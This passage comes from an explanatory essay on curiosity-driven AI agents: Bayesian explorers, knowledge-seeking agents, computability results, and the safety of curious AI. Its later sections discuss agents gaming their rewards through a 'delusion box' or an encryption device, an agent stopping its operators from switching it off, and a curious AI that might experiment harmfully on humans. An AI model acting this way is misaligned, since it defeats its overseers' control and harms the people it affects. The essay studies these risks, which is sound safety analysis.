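The closest link is *Planning to Be Surprised*, a paper from IDSIA in which Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011) asked how an agent should choose its actions to learn as fast as possible. Their agent has a prior over an unknown feature of its environment, Θ, and updates it by Bayes' rule. They measure learning progress as the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the old beliefs about Θ to the new ones. The expected progress from an action is the mutual information between Θ and the next observation, which is how much knowing one would reduce the agent's uncertainty about the other.

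The 2013 agent maximizes this same quantity. If Θ ranges over all computable environments, with AIXI's weights as the prior, the optimal explorer of Sun and colleagues essentially becomes the information-seeking agent. They cite Schmidhuber's 1991 paper and describe their work as closely connected to artificial curiosity.

Their agent also plans, using the "curiosity Q-value" of each action, which is its immediate expected information gain plus the expected gain from acting optimally afterwards. Sun and colleagues prove that calculating these values backwards from the last step gives the plan with the highest expected total gain. However, the calculation has to go through every sequence of actions and observations. With two possible actions and two possible observations at each step, looking 20 steps ahead means about a trillion sequences.

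Information gain also doesn't add up like ordinary reward. Suppose an agent is 90 per cent sure of one of two hypotheses, contrary evidence brings it down to 50 per cent, and further evidence brings it back to 90. The divergence between its old and new beliefs is 0.74 bits for the first change and 0.53 for the second. These add up to 1.27 bits, although the agent's beliefs end where they began. The falls in entropy, −0.53 and +0.53 bits, cancel. The two measures have the same expected value before an observation, so an agent can safely add up expected gains when planning, but adding up divergences afterwards overstates what it has learned.

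Sun and colleagues propose a shortcut that avoids the full calculation in environments with a limited number of states. The agent plans as if its beliefs won't change, which makes the problem small enough for standard methods. They prove that the resulting values come arbitrarily close to the optimal ones over time if the agent can get from every state to every other.

They tested the shortcut in a world of 60 states, with a cluster of five states at each end of a 50-state corridor. Movement in the corridor was predictable, while movement within the clusters was random with fixed odds that the agent had to learn. In a typical run of 4,000 steps, the planning agent travelled back and forth between the clusters and learned fastest, especially early on. An agent that always took the action with the highest immediate expected gain also did this but learned more slowly. An agent that moved at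 random seldom got through the corridor. A Q-learning agent rewarded for the information it gained never left the first cluster, because it soon knew the corridor and the reward for entering it fell almost to zero.

This failure is relevant to the comparison because Schmidhuber's 1991 agent also used Q-learning. Q-learning estimates an action's value from past rewards, but a curiosity reward shrinks as the agent learns. The planning agent calculates what it could still learn at the far end of the corridor. The test used only one small world, with a corridor built to require foresight, so it can't show how often the problem would arise elsewhere.

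### Where the parallel breaks

The idealized agents differ from Schmidhuber's in how they learn as well as how they plan. The idealized agents consider every computable world and draw all the conclusions that the evidence allows. A curious neural network has a single model with limited capacity, and its reward measures that model's progress. *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (Schmidhuber, 2007) makes the model's limits part of the definition, since what an agent can compress depends on its "current coding capabilities".

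Suppose a button shows the digits of π one by one. The ideal agent gains information until it gives the program for π more weight than the alternatives, and from then on it can predict every digit. An agent whose model is a small neural network might never find the pattern, and would then ignore the button as if the digits were noise. Two of Schmidhuber's agents with different models can therefore find different things interesting in the same world.

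An agent rewarded for compression progress can earn reward by finding a shorter description of observations it made long ago, much as Newton discovered a law in records that had been available for years. An ideal knowledge-seeking agent has already extracted everything from its old observations, so it can gain information only from new ones.

### What the theory proves

AIXI learns to predict the results of its own behaviour, but in general it doesn't learn what would have happened if it had acted differently. Orseau and colleagues prove that the information-seeking agent does learn this. Its expected information gain is a weighted average of divergences, one for each possible world, including the true one, and none of them can be negative. If no available plan offers any more information, the true world's divergence must be close to zero for every plan, so the agent's predictions are nearly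 right even for actions it won't take. Orseau and colleagues also prove that the agent doesn't treat noise as information.

The proof assumes that the true world is among the hypotheses and gives no limit on how long the learning takes. The agent also does not always identify the true world exactly. Aslanides gives the example of the hypothesis that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday, which no observation made before then can rule out.

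Leike and Hutter (2015) report in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* that in deterministic computable worlds, both kinds of agent eventually explore as well as the best possible policy, each by its own measure. In noisy worlds, only the information-seeking agent has this kind of guarantee.

Aslanides built small versions of the agents that run in a web browser. They have a limited set of hypotheses about a 10-by-10 maze and judge their plans by sampling possible futures. In the demonstration "Hooked on noise", one tile produces random observations. Both versions of the entropy-seeking agent got stuck on the noise and didn't explore, while the information-seeking agent explored the maze normally. In a maze with a tile that gives a reward three-quarters of the time, the information-seeking agent was still exploring after 200 steps, long after it had visited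 every tile it could reach, because one visit without a reward doesn't prove that a tile never gives one.

In a maze with random payouts, both entropy-seeking agents unexpectedly collected clearly more reward than an agent designed to maximize reward, and Aslanides had no good explanation for this. These experiments illustrate the theory on a small scale, but the approximations in the agents could also affect how they behave.

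### Limits on computability

Like AIXI, knowledge-seeking agents cannot run on any real computer. For agents that look a finite number of steps ahead, Leike and Hutter prove that a policy within any chosen margin of the best one can be "limit computable". This means that a program can keep revising its answer until it settles on the right one, although nobody can tell when it has settled. For an exactly optimal policy, they prove only that such a program would succeed with an oracle, an imaginary device that can determine whether any given program will ever stop.

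Knowledge-seeking can also help an agent whose goal is reward. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, from 2013, normally maximizes reward as AIXI does, but it explores for a while whenever the expected information gain exceeds a threshold, which falls towards zero over time. A later agent, Inq, from *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019), explores with a probability proportional to the expected information gain. Schmidhuber's controllers instead add the curiosity reward to the external reward at every step.

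With suitable discounting of future rewards, BayesExp's average shortfall from the best possible reward goes to zero in every computable environment, including noisy ones. AIXI has no such guarantee. Leike and Hutter expect that BayesExp isn't limit computable, but they construct a limit-computable version and prove that it has the same guarantee.

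## Would an AI driven by curiosity be safe?

An AI driven by curiosity could hurt itself or others while learning. Like any AI given a reward, it might also find a way to collect the reward without doing the intended work. Curiosity seems safer in this respect, since an agent can't learn about the world by ignoring it, but a reward for learning may still have loopholes.

### Self-deception

An agent in the real world can usually tamper with its own sensors. Ring and Orseau modelled this with a "delusion box", a device that sits between the agent and the rest of the world. At every step, the agent sends an ordinary action and a program for the box. The world responds to the action, the box runs the program on that response, and the agent observes only the result. The initial program passes everything through unchanged.

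A reward-maximizer receives its reward as part of its observation, so it can have the box replace the reward with 1, the maximum, at every step. Ring and Orseau calculate that it will start cheating this way, at the latest, once it believes the box exists with probability above 1/(2 − r), where r is the reward it expects per step without cheating. If r is 0.5, the threshold is two-thirds. The agent can leave the rest of its observations unchanged, so it still has accurate information about the world while neglecting its task. The prediction-seeking agent loses that information because it has the box replace its observations with something trivial to predict.

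The knowledge-seeking agent gains only by ruling out hypotheses about the world. From observations it has written itself, it can learn that the box exists, but nothing about the world behind it. It might try the box, but it has no reason to stay there. Ring and Orseau argue this but do not prove it. Their argument strictly applies to an agent that already knows how its environment works, and they expect the learning version to end up behaving the same way. For the later information-seeking agent, a standard result of information theory supports them, since applying a known function to an observation can never increase the information it carries about its source.

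The argument does not apply to a neural network with limited capacity, because such an agent can fail to predict the result of a computation that it set up itself. Under the 1990 error reward, a controller could fill the box with the output of a random-number generator too complicated for its world model to predict, and collect reward indefinitely. Under the improvement reward, it would need data that the model can't predict yet but soon will, which is harder to arrange but not impossible.

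An agent that doesn't falsify its observations can still be dangerous. In a second set-up, Ring and Orseau let the environment read and overwrite the agent's program, so that the agent can die. They argue that a reward-maximizer with a delusion box may then behave exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive, because only the loss of its program can interrupt its constant reward of 1. The knowledge-seeking agent still explores, but more cautiously. It would also have a reason to stop its operators from switching it off, because it would learn nothing afterwards. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made the general point in a 2016 talk at Stanford, transcribed in MIRI's *AI Alignment*. He argued that agents with very different goals will all try to acquire resources and avoid shutdown, much as travellers to Toronto and Tokyo both start by getting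 a ride to the airport.

### Encrypted data

In the same talk, Yudkowsky recalled an exchange with Schmidhuber at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of technology held in New York in October 2009. Schmidhuber had presented compression progress, the reward for finding shorter descriptions of past observations, as the principle behind science and art. By Yudkowsky's account, Schmidhuber proposed it as the only goal anyone needs to program into an advanced AI. Yudkowsky replied from the audience that the way to maximize compression progress was to build something that encrypts streams of 1s and 0s and then reveals the key.

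Yudkowsky doesn't report what Schmidhuber answered. The archive in MIRI's *Singularity Summit* links to an audio recording of the talk. Razib Khan attended and thought it was probably the best presentation there, but his write-up, *Singularity Summit 2009*, doesn't mention the exchange. In his paper on the subject, Schmidhuber makes a more modest claim than the one Yudkowsky attributes to him. He writes that the real goal of many systems is to solve problems set from outside, and he recommends curiosity as a built-in drive for agents that have little computing power and rarely receive external reward.

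To put numbers on the objection, suppose a device encrypts a million 1s with a good cipher and a secret 256-bit key. The output looks random, so the agent has to store every bit. Once the device displays the key, the agent can replace the stream with the key, the decryption program and the instruction "a million 1s", which together might take a few thousand bits. This cuts storage by more than 99 per cent, and the agent is rewarded for every bit saved, yet it has learned only a random number and perhaps how the cipher works. The device then picks a new key and starts again.

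The agent doesn't get bored with the device. It soon knows what the device does, but it can't compress the next stream until it sees the next key. The device is like an endless supply of Schmidhuber's red boxes, each with a new pattern that is easy to learn.

The loophole exists because Schmidhuber's reward compares how well the old and new compressors compress the same history. The agent loses no reward when it receives a million bits it cannot yet compress, and gains almost a million when it learns to compress them. Subtracting reward for every bit that new observations add to the compressed history would close the loophole, because each round with the device would then slightly reduce the agent's total reward. But almost any other experience would reduce it too, so the agent would do best to sit in the dark, where it has little new to observe.

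Steve Rayhawk raised essentially the same problem in 2009, using a random-number generator whose starting value, or seed, the agent can look up. Moshe Looks, then at Google, published it with an analysis of when it applies (Looks, 2010, *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*). He thanks both Rayhawk and Schmidhuber for discussions. The answer depends on whether the agent counts the time a program takes to run:

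- **Running time is free.** The agent can store the first few hundred bits of the stream along with a program that tries every key until one fits. This description is about as short as one containing the key, so the agent gains practically nothing when the device reveals it.
- **Running time has a logarithmic cost.** Schmidhuber proposed such a measure, the speed prior, in 2002. By Looks's calculation, an n-bit seed then saves about log n bits, or roughly 8 bits for a seed of 256.
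- **The agent can't afford the search.** There are about 10⁷⁷ possible keys of 256 bits. A computer that tested a billion billion of them per second would need more than 10⁵¹ years, so the agent gets the full reward when it sees the key.

The objection therefore holds for a limited compressor but not an ideal one. As Looks points out, Schmidhuber designed the principle for limited agents. Very weak agents are also safe from the objection, in a sense, because they couldn't use the key even if they had it. The problem arises for agents that can decrypt data with the key but can't break the cipher without it, and these would include any machine capable of building the device.

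Looks suggests weighting compression progress by the importance of the data, so that an agent is rewarded for understanding books or human faces but not for decoding a pseudorandom stream. He admits that this is less elegant. It also gives up much of curiosity's appeal as a goal, because somebody now has to specify what is worth knowing, and the agent may find worthless data that gets a high weight. Yudkowsky expects patches in general to fail this way, because a more capable AI considers more options, and the best one left is often just outside what the designers have forbidden.

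### Dangerous experiments

In his 2008 paper, Schmidhuber assumes that a better explanation of the past can only help an agent, "ignoring the possibility that curiosity may actually be harmful." Much of reinforcement learning theory, including the proof by Sun and colleagues, similarly assumes that an agent can get from any state to any other, which means that no mistake is permanent.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, drop this assumption. They study reward-maximizers that are guaranteed, in every computable environment, to close the gap between their expected reward and the best they could still achieve as time goes on. Because the comparison is with what is still achievable, an agent that has fallen into a pit counts as optimal once it does as well as any agent could from the bottom.

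Their theorem needs one assumption about the true environment, which they call "No Heaven". The assumption is that no course of action makes the agent's future reward approach the maximum and stay there. Given this, for any event, the agent will with probability 1 either cause it or lose the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated". Losing the ability here means that no recognizable situation keeps recurring in which some computable plan would cause the event, within a fixed number of steps, with at least some fixed probability.

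In a rough version of the argument, suppose a red button has hurt the agent every time so far. There is a computable environment that matches everything the agent has seen but in which the next press leads to maximum reward forever. To keep its guarantee in that environment too, the agent has to keep pressing the button from time to time, since no number of bad results rules out every environment of this kind. If each press carries a 1 per cent risk of destruction, the agent has a 37 per cent chance of surviving a hundred presses and about a 0.004 per cent chance of surviving a thousand. Only an agent that already gets almost the maximum reward could stop without losing the guarantee, because no button could offer it anything much better, so the argument has to assume that the agent is not in that position.

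Cohen and colleagues call the alternative, an agent unable to destroy itself, "incapacitated" because a person or an autopilot that could find no means of self-destruction would have lost most ordinary abilities as well. Even using a pen can be dangerous, for example. They make an exception for a chess program, which loses nothing by being unable to destroy itself.

Two of the agents covered by the theorem, BayesExp and Inq, explore by seeking information. A third, the Thompson sampling agent, instead picks a hypothesis at random, according to how probable it considers each one, and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true. Since the theorem covers all three, the danger lies in requiring optimal behaviour in every possible world, and curiosity is only one way to meet that requirement. Schmidhuber's agents aren't guaranteed to meet it, and the theorem doesn't apply to them. The theorem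 also doesn't specify when the disaster would happen, and it might be very far off.

Seven years earlier, Orseau and colleagues had reported that their information-seeking agent avoids actions leading to inescapable traps. This is compatible with the theorem because their agent has a different goal, which is to gather as much information as possible, and a trap would prevent it from learning more. It doesn't have to find the highest reward in every environment, so it needn't keep testing the red button. BayesExp, which must find that reward, explores in bursts. During each burst it seeks whatever information it can get within that time, ignoring what a trap would prevent it from learning later.

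How much protection this gives depends on what else the agent could learn. Suppose an untested button is equally likely to be harmless or fatal, so pressing it would give the agent 1 bit of information. The agent could also learn 50 bits elsewhere. If it presses the button first, it expects to learn 1 + ½ × 50 = 26 bits. If it presses the button last, it learns all 51. An agent that doesn't mind waiting will leave the button until the end, but it will then press it, because it has 1 bit to gain and nothing else left to learn. The protection also works only if the agent suspects in advance that the button could be fatal. And it covers only threats to the agent's own learning, so curiosity would give the agent no reason to avoid an experiment that poisoned a city but left the laboratory intact.

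Cohen and colleagues propose a different kind of agent, Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, who might be a human. Mentee calculates how much information it could expect to gain from exploration periods of various lengths. The more it could gain, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose the actions. Its curiosity therefore determines only when to explore. Cohen and colleagues prove that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as its mentor and that the probability of handing over control falls to zero. In a small simulated environment with irreversible mistakes and a weak mentor, Mentee did better than the mentor and the existing agents with optimality guarantees.

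This guarantee is weaker than the one it replaces. Mentee may never discover a strategy far better than the mentor's, and a mentor who takes fatal risks while exploring exposes Mentee to them too. The weaker guarantee still seems worth accepting for an agent in a dangerous world, since people and animals also rarely learn which mushrooms are poisonous by trying them all.

### Are humans interesting enough to keep?

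Optimists think a curious AI would want to keep humans around. Schmidhuber has argued in interviews that advanced AIs will be fascinated by life and by their own origins in human civilization, at least until they fully understand them. When Elon Musk launched his AI company xAI in July 2023, he similarly expected a "maximally curious" AI to favour humanity because a universe with humans is more interesting than one without.

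This argument has some merit, because humans constantly produce new and partly predictable data in their languages, inventions and conflicts, and nobody can restore a civilization after destroying it. A knowledge-seeker that avoids traps because they end its learning has a similar reason to avoid wiping out a rich source of observations. It would at least be more cautious about doing so than a machine built to make as many paperclips as possible.

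But Schmidhuber's version holds only "until they fully understand them". An AI that had learned all it could about humans would be bored with them, as the robot was with its light switch. Even before then, it might not need living humans, since it could keep finding new patterns in old records.

Humans would also have to be more interesting than anything else the AI could do with the same matter and energy. Anna Salamon, then a researcher at the institute now called MIRI, argued at the 2009 summit that even an AI that wanted trading partners could probably design better ones than humans, according to rough notes posted in reply to Jata (2009), in *Singularity Summit*. An AI could probably design better objects of study too. Schmidhuber estimates that a human brain could store a lifetime of sensory input at about 100,000 bits per second. The encryption device could produce a million bits every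 second and then reveal the key to nearly all of them. An AI that counted only the bits it saved would get far more reward from the device than from people.

Even an AI that stayed interested in humans forever might treat them badly, much as entomologists kill and pin the beetles that fascinate them. None of the curiosity rewards contains a term for the welfare of what the agent observes, and an experiment that frightens or injures people can be as informative as a kind one, or more so. An AI might keep a human population alive for centuries in order to experiment on it.

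Asked in *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* whether researchers should first work out how to make AI provably friendly, Schmidhuber replied that all attempts to ensure that only such AIs exist "seem doomed". He does not offer curiosity as a safeguard. He expects that once somebody publishes a practical recipe for self-improving AI, users will give it many different goals, often in conflict with those of humans, and competition for physical resources will decide which AIs prevail. If he is right, friendly curious AIs would help only if they could compete with the others.

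A designer could also add an external penalty for harming people, like the pain in the earlier wall example. That pain was −1, so a curiosity reward of 2 at the wall would have outweighed it. A fixed penalty deters an agent only from experiments whose expected reward is smaller than the penalty, and compression progress has no fixed upper limit.
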